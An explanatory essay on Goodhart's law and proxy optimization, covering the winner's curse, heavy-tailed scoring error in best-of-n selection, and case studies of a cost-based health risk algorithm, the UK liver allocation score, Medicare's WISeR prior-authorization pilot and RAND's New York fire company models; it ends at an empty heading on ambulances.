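In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that patterns in data tend to break down when people try to use them for control (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

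*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal moved together, as the council's software did after (8, 2). In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Popular library-van stops may tend to have shelters, but building a shelter at an unpopular stop won't bring in readers. In *adversarial* Goodhart, people game the measure, as when a driver lends books to friends to raise the count. *Regressional* Goodhart arises whenever the proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal, even without extremes or cheating, as when a basketball team picks its players on height alone.

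Regressional Goodhart also affects people who compare honest estimates. Suppose three plans are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because picking the highest estimate tends to select a plan whose value was overestimated. With ten plans the average is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse and proposed a Bayesian correction, which in simple cases moves each estimate towards what similar plans usually achieve. The chosen plan falls short of its estimate by less, on average, when the plans' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the 2006 paper's numbers, but this pattern still held.

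The winner's curse inflates the winner's score, but it doesn't necessarily make the winner a bad choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the winner's lead is real. If half the variation in measured scores reflects real differences, then on average half of the winner's lead is real. In that case, with a hundred candidates whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores 2.51 above the average and is truly about 1.25 better. With three candidates, it is truly about 0.42 better. A wider search therefore increases both the winner's true value and the amount by which its score overstates that value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise predicts that choosing the treatment with the highest estimate will do well at keeping losses small, even though that estimate is a poor forecast.

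The problem is worse when most of the candidate changes are harmful. If a change truly lowers performance by 1 and the test's error has a standard deviation of 1, the test will sometimes show an improvement, and the average gain measured in those cases is about 0.53. A wrong model can produce misleading estimates even without noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the fitted model predicts at least three-quarters of the best possible result, but the chosen treatment yields zero.

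### Why heavy-tailed error is worse

Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed when they are occasionally extreme, rather than almost never. Whether errors are heavy-tailed matters a great deal to anyone who picks the option with the highest score. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a common method in which a language model produces many candidate answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest scorer. They assume that the score equals true value plus an independent error, and that true value is bounded.

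If errors are normally distributed, the winner's true value keeps rising towards the best available as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, it levels off. If the errors have still heavier tails, the winner's true value eventually falls back to that of a candidate picked at random.

How much a very high score indicates about merit depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, each further unit of error is much rarer than the one before, so a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a good candidate with an error of 9 than from a poor one with an error of 10. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, an error of 1,000 is barely less likely than one of 999, so a huge score is almost no evidence of merit.

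In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found a downturn for all four of the heaviest-tailed errors, at each of six levels of correlation between score and true value. A higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller but did not remove it. A much milder heavy-tailed error produced no downturn within 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that one must eventually occur. Results that are still improving when a test stops can therefore still get worse in a larger search.

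These results change if the error depends on the true value. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors vary most among the worst candidates, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi then dropped the assumption that the error and the true value are independent. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur with low true values, and optimization drives the true value to its minimum. This happens faster when the tail is lighter, so heavier tails are not always worse.

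### When a crude proxy is good enough

Public bodies often have to choose between a crude measure and none. Marklund and colleagues are pessimistic about full optimization, but they also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that some proxy, pursued with limited force, does better than acting with no information, however little information an objective may contain. The theorem requires only that the uninformed choices sometimes differ in true value. It does not identify the proxy or the right amount of force, so an organization would still have to find both by watching results.

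The bound in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* implies that full optimization can also be safe if the proxy overrates no option by much and rates at least one good option about right. Failures may also be uncommon in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and scoring model, using real answers from language models, and found few failures, all in code generation. But there were only 32 answers to each prompt, so the search was shallow.

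People usually defend a proxy by pointing to its correlation with the goal. A positive correlation can guarantee that a cautious first step improves results. Suppose a system makes each action more common in proportion to how often it has led to success, as measured by the proxy. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that this improves on current behaviour in any given situation if the actions that do better than average on the proxy also tend to do better on the true goal. Because the correlation has to hold across the actions the system takes now, somebody must measure it again once the system's behaviour has changed.

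A strong correlation between x and U does not guarantee that increasing x further will help. If the council had recorded both at each whole hour from x = 2 to x = 8, it would have found a correlation of 0.98, but the next hour would still have made things worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same pattern in road traffic. Higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes under typical human driving, yet a policy that optimized average speed did worse than human drivers on the true reward.

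Correlation with true quality is an especially weak test of how a proxy scores rare options, because they barely affect it. In a three-option example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy gives the worst option the highest score. The proxy still correlates positively with quality because that option appears only 2 per cent of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend checking the true value of the top-scoring options separately, instead of relying on an average over all options.

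But a weak correlation among those top options doesn't prove failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when goal and error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among the highest scorers shrinks towards zero while their true value keeps rising. A council that finds no correlation among its ten best-scoring plans may still have ten good plans.

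## Which framing errors have been documented in healthcare?

Health systems record diagnoses, test results, bills and deaths, so researchers can sometimes compare the quantity a system optimized with what happened to patients. They have done this for an American programme for very ill people and for the British scheme that allocates donor livers. A third case, an American trial of AI-assisted insurance approvals, is less than a year old, but the government has published its formula for paying the companies involved.

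### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. The researchers had access to its inputs, scores and objective function, which is unusual for outsiders. Health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

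The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

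Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

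The explanation was the target variable. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so it would have passed a test against that target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues drew on earlier research for other explanations, including transport, jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. A more accurate cost model would not have removed the bias, because the difference in spending was real.

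A simulation estimated how many places were at stake. It replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The increase is a measure of the disparity, not a forecast of what better software would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the same year that the score was supposed to predict.

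As a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues used the same method to train three new models on other target variables, then checked them on patients held back from training. The table shows the share of all costs and illnesses found in each model's top 3 per cent of patients, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target variable | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Active chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the group |
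|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions captured about 40 per cent more illness and nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The three models otherwise look rather similar, so a team that compared them only on accuracy could have justified choosing any of them.

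Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the ranking, but they corrected little of it. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

Total cost was a doubtful target even for saving money, which was one of the programme's aims. These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost would have matched the purpose better. The choice of cost was still understandable, since the Society of Actuaries also judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost when it evaluated ten leading ones.

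The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Later work supports replacing cost as the prediction target. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compares two simple models that differ only in whether they predict cost or the number of conditions. Predicting conditions substantially reduced the racial gap, by about 0.47 conditions overall. The paper's audit flagged no group of patients for whom the model predicting conditions was badly wrong.

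For organizations that have only cost data, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) suggests leaving out some predictors as a partial remedy. This can make the selection both fairer and more accurate about medical need. Past spending, for example, helps predict future spending partly because it reflects how easily a person can get care, which is what makes cost a poor guide to illness. It may also be possible to catch a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that identified the least biased of the three targets using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

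All these comparisons use existing records, so they show who would get a place but not whether anyone's health would improve. The replacement measure counts only chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are. It also doesn't measure the treatment effect, which is how much the programme would help a given patient.

### Five years in place of a lifetime

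In March 2018 the UK changed how it offers livers from deceased donors. Previously, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Under the new scheme, most livers from brain-dead donors go to named adults on a national list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more life-years gained from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

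For each available liver, a computer ranks compatible patients by their Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper on the *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) defines the score as estimated five-year survival with that liver minus estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. In symbols,

score = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

where S₁(t) is the patient's chance of being alive t years after the transplant, and S₀(t) is the chance of being alive after t years without one. The integral adds up the difference over five years and gives an amount of extra life, which the scheme expresses in days. Anything that happens after the fifth year counts for nothing.

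In this example with invented figures, one liver is available and two patients could use it. Their lifespans are assumed to be known, to keep the sums simple.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 2 | 0.75 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Full gain | 33 | 11.25 |
| Years with a transplant, cut off at five | 5 | 5 |
| Gain that the score counts | 3 | 4.25 |

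The older patient ranks first, by 4.25 to 3, although the younger one would gain almost three times as many years. The cut-off excludes 30 of the younger patient's 33 years but only 7 of the older patient's 11.25. If the aim is to gain life-years and neither patient will ever be offered another liver, the framing loss is 33 − 11.25 = 21.75 years.

The ranking looks better if a second liver arrives a year later. The older patient would be dead by then, but the younger one could still receive it, so offering the first liver to the older patient saves both. The five-year limit therefore does most harm when younger patients are repeatedly passed over because new patients with higher scores keep joining the list.

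There are signs that this can happen. After the change, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. In modelling with records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, the median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Standard measures of liver disease severity did not differ by age. Predicted survival after a transplant was also almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, out of a possible 1,826. The groups differed in predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

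Nearly all of the difference in scores between older and younger patients came from how soon the model predicted they would die without a transplant. With a longer horizon, survival after the operation would also separate the two groups. As it is, older patients in the model could reach a score likely to bring an offer before their disease met the minimum criteria for a transplant, while many younger patients had to wait until their disease was highly urgent.

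Limited data was a practical reason for a short horizon. Most people on the list have received a transplant, died or left it within two years, so there is little data even for the last three of the five years. A 20-year horizon would require estimates of how long people survive without a transplant, and almost no waiting-list records could support them.

The scheme's defenders point to its results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years. Survival after a transplant did not worsen, and survival measured from the day a patient joined the list improved. Death rates on the list also became more similar across age groups.

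This is good evidence that the scheme as a whole reduced early deaths, but weaker evidence that the score did. The same reform also replaced regional offering with a national list, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Two years of results also can't show whether the scheme lost life-years in the third decade after a transplant, when much of the younger patient's gain occurs in the example above.

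NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score once, for a different reason. Its monitoring committee noticed that patients with liver cancer were receiving few offers. NHS Blood and Transplant's results paper (2021) describes 14 simulations of how different versions of the score would have allocated 559 livers from 2018–19. With the original version, a cancer patient ranked first for 5 per cent of the livers, although cancer patients made up 21 per cent of the waiting list. The results depended heavily on which year's patients the statisticians used as the baseline for survival on the list, so the low ranking of cancer patients was largely due to a fault in the estimates.

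By the working group's estimates, the two versions that yielded the most patient-years, about 4,130 each, put cancer patients first for only 2 or 3 per cent of livers. The group rejected both and recommended a version that yielded 3,886 patient-years and put cancer patients first for 15 per cent. In effect, it added a fairness constraint to the original objective.

Younger patients did not benefit from this choice. In the recommended simulation, people aged 17 to 49 received 131 livers, compared with 156 in reality, and people aged 60 or over received 252, compared with 213. The group acknowledged the shift and attributed it to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who tend to be older. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 Month Monitoring Report* dates the resulting update of the estimates to 4 October 2022.

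A formal review followed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from SCR*, a 2025 committee paper, reported that the organization's statisticians were helping to make any changes needed to ensure "that no patients are disadvantaged". The *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* policy (2025) still offered livers through the scheme from October of that year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, which covers work planned for 2026, announced that the review was complete and implementation would follow.

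The error was in the time horizon. Ranking patients by predicted benefit was sensible, and the score is criticized here by the scheme's own standard, life-years. Some people would reject that standard because it favours the young, and they may see nothing wrong with a score that puts the patient closest to death first, though they would be defending a different aim from the scheme's stated one.

### Payment for refusals

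Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Its traditional form has seldom required doctors to get prior authorization, which is the insurer's approval before treatment. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). It covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One technology company in each state reviews authorization requests with the help of AI.

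According to CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the law behind the pilot allows CMS to test ways of cutting spending "while preserving or enhancing the quality of care". CMS had reason to expect quick decisions, because some private insurers using similar technology had reported almost instant approvals when the criteria were very clear.

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the companies earn a payment when they refuse a request and the refusal stands. To calculate the payment, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends in that area when a patient has the procedure. It reduces this by the percentage of claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors were already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, then multiplies the result by 25 per cent and by a quality multiplier.

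If a procedure costs Medicare $1,000 and had an earlier refusal rate of 10 per cent, a company with a quality score of 85 per cent or more earns $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $225 for refusing it. CMS pays 95 per cent of that amount if the score is between 60 and 84 per cent, and 90 per cent, or $202.50, if it is lower. The company earns nothing for an approval, even if it is quick and correct.

Under the formula, the company also earns nothing when a doctor stops ordering a useless procedure, because there is no request to refuse. Yet this might be the pilot's best result, since Medicare saves the whole $1,000.

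CMS argues that the design discourages wrongful refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the safeguards:

- A qualified clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician.
- The company can earn only one payment per patient for each procedure, and loses it if the refusal is overturned.
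- CMS audits decisions, and can withhold payment or end a company's participation for poor performance.

How well the financial safeguards work depends on how often doctors persist in challenging refusals. Suppose a wrongful refusal earns the company $225 if it stands and costs it $40 in extra reviewing if the doctor gets it reversed. If doctors reverse 80 per cent of wrongful refusals, the company still gains an average of 0.2 × $225 − 0.8 × $40 = $13 on each. With these invented figures, wrongful refusals become unprofitable only when doctors reverse more than about 85 per cent of them. This calculation leaves out audits and the threat of losing the contract, which may well be stronger deterrents than the payment rules.

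Formal appeals are harder to use than resubmissions. After a refusal, no one can appeal until the doctor has carried out the procedure, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. Few doctors or patients will want to take that financial risk, so a low number of appeals would be weak evidence that the refusals were right. In June 2026, Democratic lawmakers pressed CMS to release more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

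There is much better evidence of delays. Companies are supposed to decide within three days, or two in urgent cases. Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Arizona's company had sent no decision letters, and Ohio's had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS warned doctors in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the fallback route could take longer than 72 hours. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

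Doctors and patients told Tahir (2026) that Medicare's pilot of AI in prior authorization was "horrendous" (*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition, was refused a steroid injection three times and was outraged to learn that AI was involved (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. Writing for the group, Cohen (2026) concluded that the pilot had caused widespread delays and denials and that there were reports of harm to patients (*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*).

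Most of these problems are failures of execution. A missing portal or an unsent letter would have delayed care under any payment formula, and New Jersey's company told CMS it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. CMS's letter to Washington's company is the evidence that bears most directly on the incentive. In it, CMS mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules. Hanson points out that the letters do not show that anyone lost care they needed.

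The pilot has reduced the use of the targeted procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months. Compared with other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent and the other targeted procedures by about 20 per cent, while procedures outside the pilot did not change significantly. The figures include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been steeper. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University, 2026) also describes the declines as significant.

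A fall of this size is what CMS wanted if the procedures that weren't done were useless, but it is a serious harm if many of them were needed. Usage figures can't show which is true. To find out, clinicians with no stake in the result would have to review the refused patients' records, and they would need some information about how those patients fared.

Few people would object to WISeR's goal of reducing waste without lowering quality, but its payment formula is flawed because it counts refusals that stand, whether they were right or the doctor gave up. This is a flaw in the companies' incentives, and their software does not necessarily have the same objective. Jeff Marr, a health economist at Brown University, told Knowles that the models are "a complete black box".

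The pilot also has few options for a programme meant to control spending. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that skin substitutes, which doctors use on wounds that won't heal, account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services and of its growth. That growth was largely due to rising prices, which refusing requests does not directly lower. CMS addressed prices separately by standardizing what Medicare pays for skin substitutes across the country.

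## Which framing errors have been documented in emergency services and infrastructure?

Fire departments can measure how fast their engines arrive, but they can't observe how far a fire would have spread if an engine had come two minutes later. This makes it harder for them to test a proxy than it is for hospitals, which can compare a proxy with what later happened to each patient. In New York in the early 1970s, estimates of arrival times helped decide which neighbourhoods lost fire companies.

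### New York's fire project

In January 1968, New York City hired the RAND Corporation, a think tank known for military research, to study its fire department. The project ran until 1975 under the joint New York City–RAND Institute and relied on computer models long before modern AI. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) recounts its history, and Peter Kolesar was one of the modellers. Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms rose from 116,000 a year to 227,000, while the department's resources barely grew. Some fire companies, each a crew with its engine or ladder truck, went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour.

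The project began by correcting other people's framing of the problem. Nearly everyone wanted a new high-tech communications system, but Swersey (1971), in *Applications of Systems Analysis to Urban Fire Protection*, traced the delays to a single point in the dispatching office, where staff decided which companies to send for essentially one alarm at a time. The department tried splitting a borough between two decision-makers, and in one test the office handled a record 43 alarms in an hour.

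The unions wanted more companies. The department's rule was to send three engines and two ladder trucks to an alarm from a street box, or as many of them as were free. A simulation of the Bronx showed that new companies would mostly fill out these responses, so more trucks would go to each alarm and workloads would fall much less than expected. The researchers then tested a combination that neither the unions nor the managers had proposed, sending fewer trucks at first and adding a few units at night. Workloads dropped, and even the third engine arrived sooner on average, because more companies were free when they were needed.

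### How response time came to stand for lives

Swersey gives the fire department's main objective as minimizing the loss of life and property, but the simulation compared policies by response time. The modellers knew these were different. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses the use of "internal" measures of performance as proxies for "global" ones, and the difficulty of handling loss of life, which is important but rare. Thomson (2012), a consultant on fire operations, quotes the team's 1975 explanation that they "presumed" a policy with shorter response times would also save lives and property, although they did not know by how much.

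*Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an extract from the Wallaces' 1998 book, describes a memo from 1972 or 1973 in which Edward Ignall, one of the modellers, asked what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed comparing the damage in fire records with the distance the engines had travelled, but noted that the department had no good measure of how big a fire was when the engines arrived, that some fires burned for a long time before anyone noticed them, and that some grew much faster than others.

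RAND eventually published a test of this kind, *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), based on 115,000 structural fires from 1968 to 1970. It counted a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15 per cent of the building's contents. In nine of the ten cases examined, the farther the first company had travelled, the larger the estimated share of fires that were serious when it arrived. In wooden-framed and other non-fireproof buildings, the increase was typically about 5 per cent per mile.

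So the presumption was right about the direction of the effect. But the test appeared more than four years after the first closings, and it measured property damage, not deaths. It also did not establish whether an extra minute matters equally in a crowded tenement and a detached house, which a city needs to know before it trades delays in one against delays in the other.

### How the modellers estimated travel time

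Nobody at the department knew how fast fire engines went. In the summer of 1971, thirteen ladder companies and two battalion chiefs' cars timed their journeys with stopwatches and measured them with odometers. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner, in *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances*, analyzed the results, more than 2,000 observations. They reasoned that on a short run a truck speeds up for the first half and slows down for the second, so time grows with the square root of distance. On a longer run it reaches a cruising speed, and each extra mile then adds the same time. The fitted curve for a journey of D miles, in minutes, was

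T = 2.88√D for D up to 0.88, and T = 1.35 + 1.53D beyond that.

A half-mile run should therefore take 2.04 minutes, and the measured average was 2.08.

The sample of fifteen units included no engines, because their odometers did not record tenths of a mile, and it left out the busiest companies to spare them extra work. The finding that traffic mattered less than expected rested partly on 27 journeys between eight and nine in the morning, when speeds fell by about 20 per cent. The Wallaces also object to the sample, but they place eleven of the units in Lower Manhattan and none in the Bronx, whereas Kolesar and colleagues list nine in all of Manhattan and two in the Bronx.

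A second formula, the "square-root law", covered whole districts. Under this law, the average distance from a fire to the nearest available company is proportional to √(A/N), where A is the district's area and N is the number of companies free to respond. The law explains why the models tended to select busy neighbourhoods when the city wanted cuts.

In a hypothetical example, two districts are the same size and trucks travel at a constant speed. The busy district has 16 companies and an average travel time of two minutes, while the quiet one has 4 companies and an average of four minutes. Closing one company in the busy district multiplies its average travel time by √(16/15), which adds about 4 seconds. Closing one in the quiet district multiplies its average by √(4/3), which adds about 37 seconds. Closing the company in the busy district therefore adds less total delay, unless that district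 has more than about 9.4 times as many fires as the quiet one.

That calculation assumes that every company is waiting in its firehouse. If half of the busy district's companies are already out, closing one adds about 12 seconds per fire, and the break-even point drops to roughly 3.2 times as many fires. This was realistic, since RAND reported that about half of the Bronx's companies were typically unavailable on a summer evening. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) accounted for busy companies by taking the alarm rate and the time spent on each alarm as inputs. The Wallaces object that the planners used average availability, including an average for peak hours, rather than the worst a neighbourhood might face.

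### The changes of November 1972

In November 1972 the department disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer trucks at first to alarms that seemed less serious. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the team's 1975 article, puts the savings at more than $5 million a year and describes the new distribution of companies as more equitable.

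According to the Wallaces, RAND judged what was "equitable" by sorting the city into seven classes of fire hazard and comparing average response times among districts of the same class. Under the rule Thomson quotes from the 1975 article, a district with favourable times could lose a company and still do as well as others with the same hazard. But a district might have favourable times because the city had put extra companies there to deal with its many fires, and those companies would now look like a surplus.

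Measuring response time did not by itself require this rule. In *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems*, Walker (1974) imagines a city dividing ten fire companies between two districts of about equal size, one with many fires and one with few. To minimize total response time, the city should put eight companies in the busy district and two in the quiet one. To give both districts the same average response time, it should put five in each. Walker, a member of the RAND team, concludes that there is no single correct answer and that most cities compromise.

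Under the square-root law, the 8–2 split gives the shortest average journey to a fire if the busy district has eight times as many fires. The equal split makes the average journey about 14 per cent longer, but under the 8–2 split people in the quiet district wait twice as long as people in the busy one. Walker thought the quiet district's residents would object, since they pay taxes too and should not suffer heavily for being careful. A more accurate travel-time model would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

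A similar pattern appeared later in New York, without RAND's involvement. Thomson examined six fire companies that the city closed in 2003 and twenty that it proposed to close in 2011, when the department's criteria included average response times and workload. Twenty-one of the 26 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls. Thomson argues that the city adds companies where fires are common, which shortens response times there, and then treats the short times as a reason to cut. The fire officers' union hosts Thomson's article and had an interest in the outcome, but the article's maps use the department's own incident data.

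### The case against the models

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who studied the city's fires for decades, have made the most detailed criticism. They argue that the decisive mistake was to judge the service by response times and availability instead of deaths, injuries and damage. The models also measured response time only until the truck reached the alarm box. The Wallaces estimate that getting water onto the fire takes another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. They also found some of the hazard classes meaningless. Greenwich Village, for example, was in the class for valuable commercial property, although its buildings resembled those of districts in other classes.

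Their most serious charge is that the cuts "triggered an epidemic of building fires". They believe that fires spread through a neighbourhood somewhat like a disease, because a badly damaged building drives out tenants, landlords abandon the buildings nearby, and the empty buildings burn. If that is right, RAND's models also had the wrong boundary, because the alarm rate was an input that closures could not change. In the models, a closure could delay engines but could never cause more fires.

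The journalist Joe Flood brought the story to a wider public in his 2010 book, *The Fires*. SysCoI's *Why the Bronx burned* (2019), a repost of an article by Flood, calls RAND's reliance on response time its first mistake. It says RAND recommended closing 13 companies and opening seven, which matches the official count of six disbanded and seven moved if each move counts as a closing and an opening. Flood also blamed the fire chief, John O'Hagan, for using the models for political ends. The publisher's summary, Penguin Random House's *A revealing account of the first time computer modeling met City Hall*, attributes the displacement of more than 600,000 people entirely to the deliberate withdrawal of fire protection. Flood used archives, but Harvard Magazine's 2010 article on the book reports that most of his research was interviews with firefighters, politicians and residents.

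### The replies

In a 1980 journal exchange, the modellers' *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* complained that the Wallaces were repeating old allegations under the pretext of commenting on an article that barely mentioned New York. In their later history, Green and Kolesar present the models as one influence among several, some of them openly political, and say that when the mayor's office demanded closings, the models helped to find the least harmful ones. This is a fair defence of the modellers' role, but it doesn't show that the models used the right definition of harm.

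The longest reply to Flood is *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a page-by-page rebuttal by Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, evidently a close relative of the chief. Wolfe points out that RAND did not make the decisions, that it stated the limitations of its studies in the studies themselves, and that Flood cites no internal fire department document explaining why any company closed. Some of the companies described as closed hardly moved, including one Bronx ladder company that reopened at the same address under a new number.

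Wolfe also counts ten companies opened and five disbanded in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977. But this period includes the expansion of the late 1960s, so the net gain is weak evidence about the cuts that followed. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

Wolfe also argues from deaths per fire, which one study found to be 0.0061 from 1958 to 1971 and 0.0054 from 1972 to 1978. This suggests that firefighters did not become less effective once a fire had started, but it does not answer the Wallaces' main charge. If the closings caused more fires, both deaths and fires would rise, and the ratio could stay the same or even fall.

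The courts did not settle the matter either. Firefighters' unions and residents sued in 1972 and 1974, claiming that the city had chosen the closings on racial grounds. Green and Kolesar write that the analysis helped defeat the lawsuits. Wolfe gives a more exact account, in which the judges refused to halt the closings while the cases continued, and the plaintiffs later dropped the lawsuits before any final ruling on the claim.

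### What remains unproved about the fires

Alarms had nearly doubled before RAND began work, and the Wallaces themselves date the contagious spread of fires to 1968, four years before the first closings. The cuts therefore cannot have started the crisis, though they could have made it worse.

The annual totals that Wolfe reproduces fit more than one explanation. The Bronx had 10,937 structural fires in 1969, 13,996 in 1976 and 10,054 in 1978. The Wallaces would expect the rise after a series of cuts. The later fall could mean either that the closings did not cause the rise or that many of the buildings most likely to burn were already gone.

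Comparing each neighbourhood before and after a closing would not help much, because the department tended to close companies in places that had many of them, and those places also had many fires, old housing and landlords who were abandoning their buildings. At nearly the same time, the department also sent fewer trucks to many alarms, cut engine crews from five to four in 1975, and laid off 1,600 firefighters that July, although it soon rehired many of them. Neither side cites a figure that isolates the effect of closing a company.

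The evidence that the department made a framing error is stronger than the evidence that the error caused the Bronx fires. The department's stated aim was to protect life and property, but it chose closings partly with a rule that made fire companies look surplus in the places with the most fires, and it did so before anyone had measured how much harm slower responses would do. Nobody knows how many homes or lives were lost as a result.

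### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

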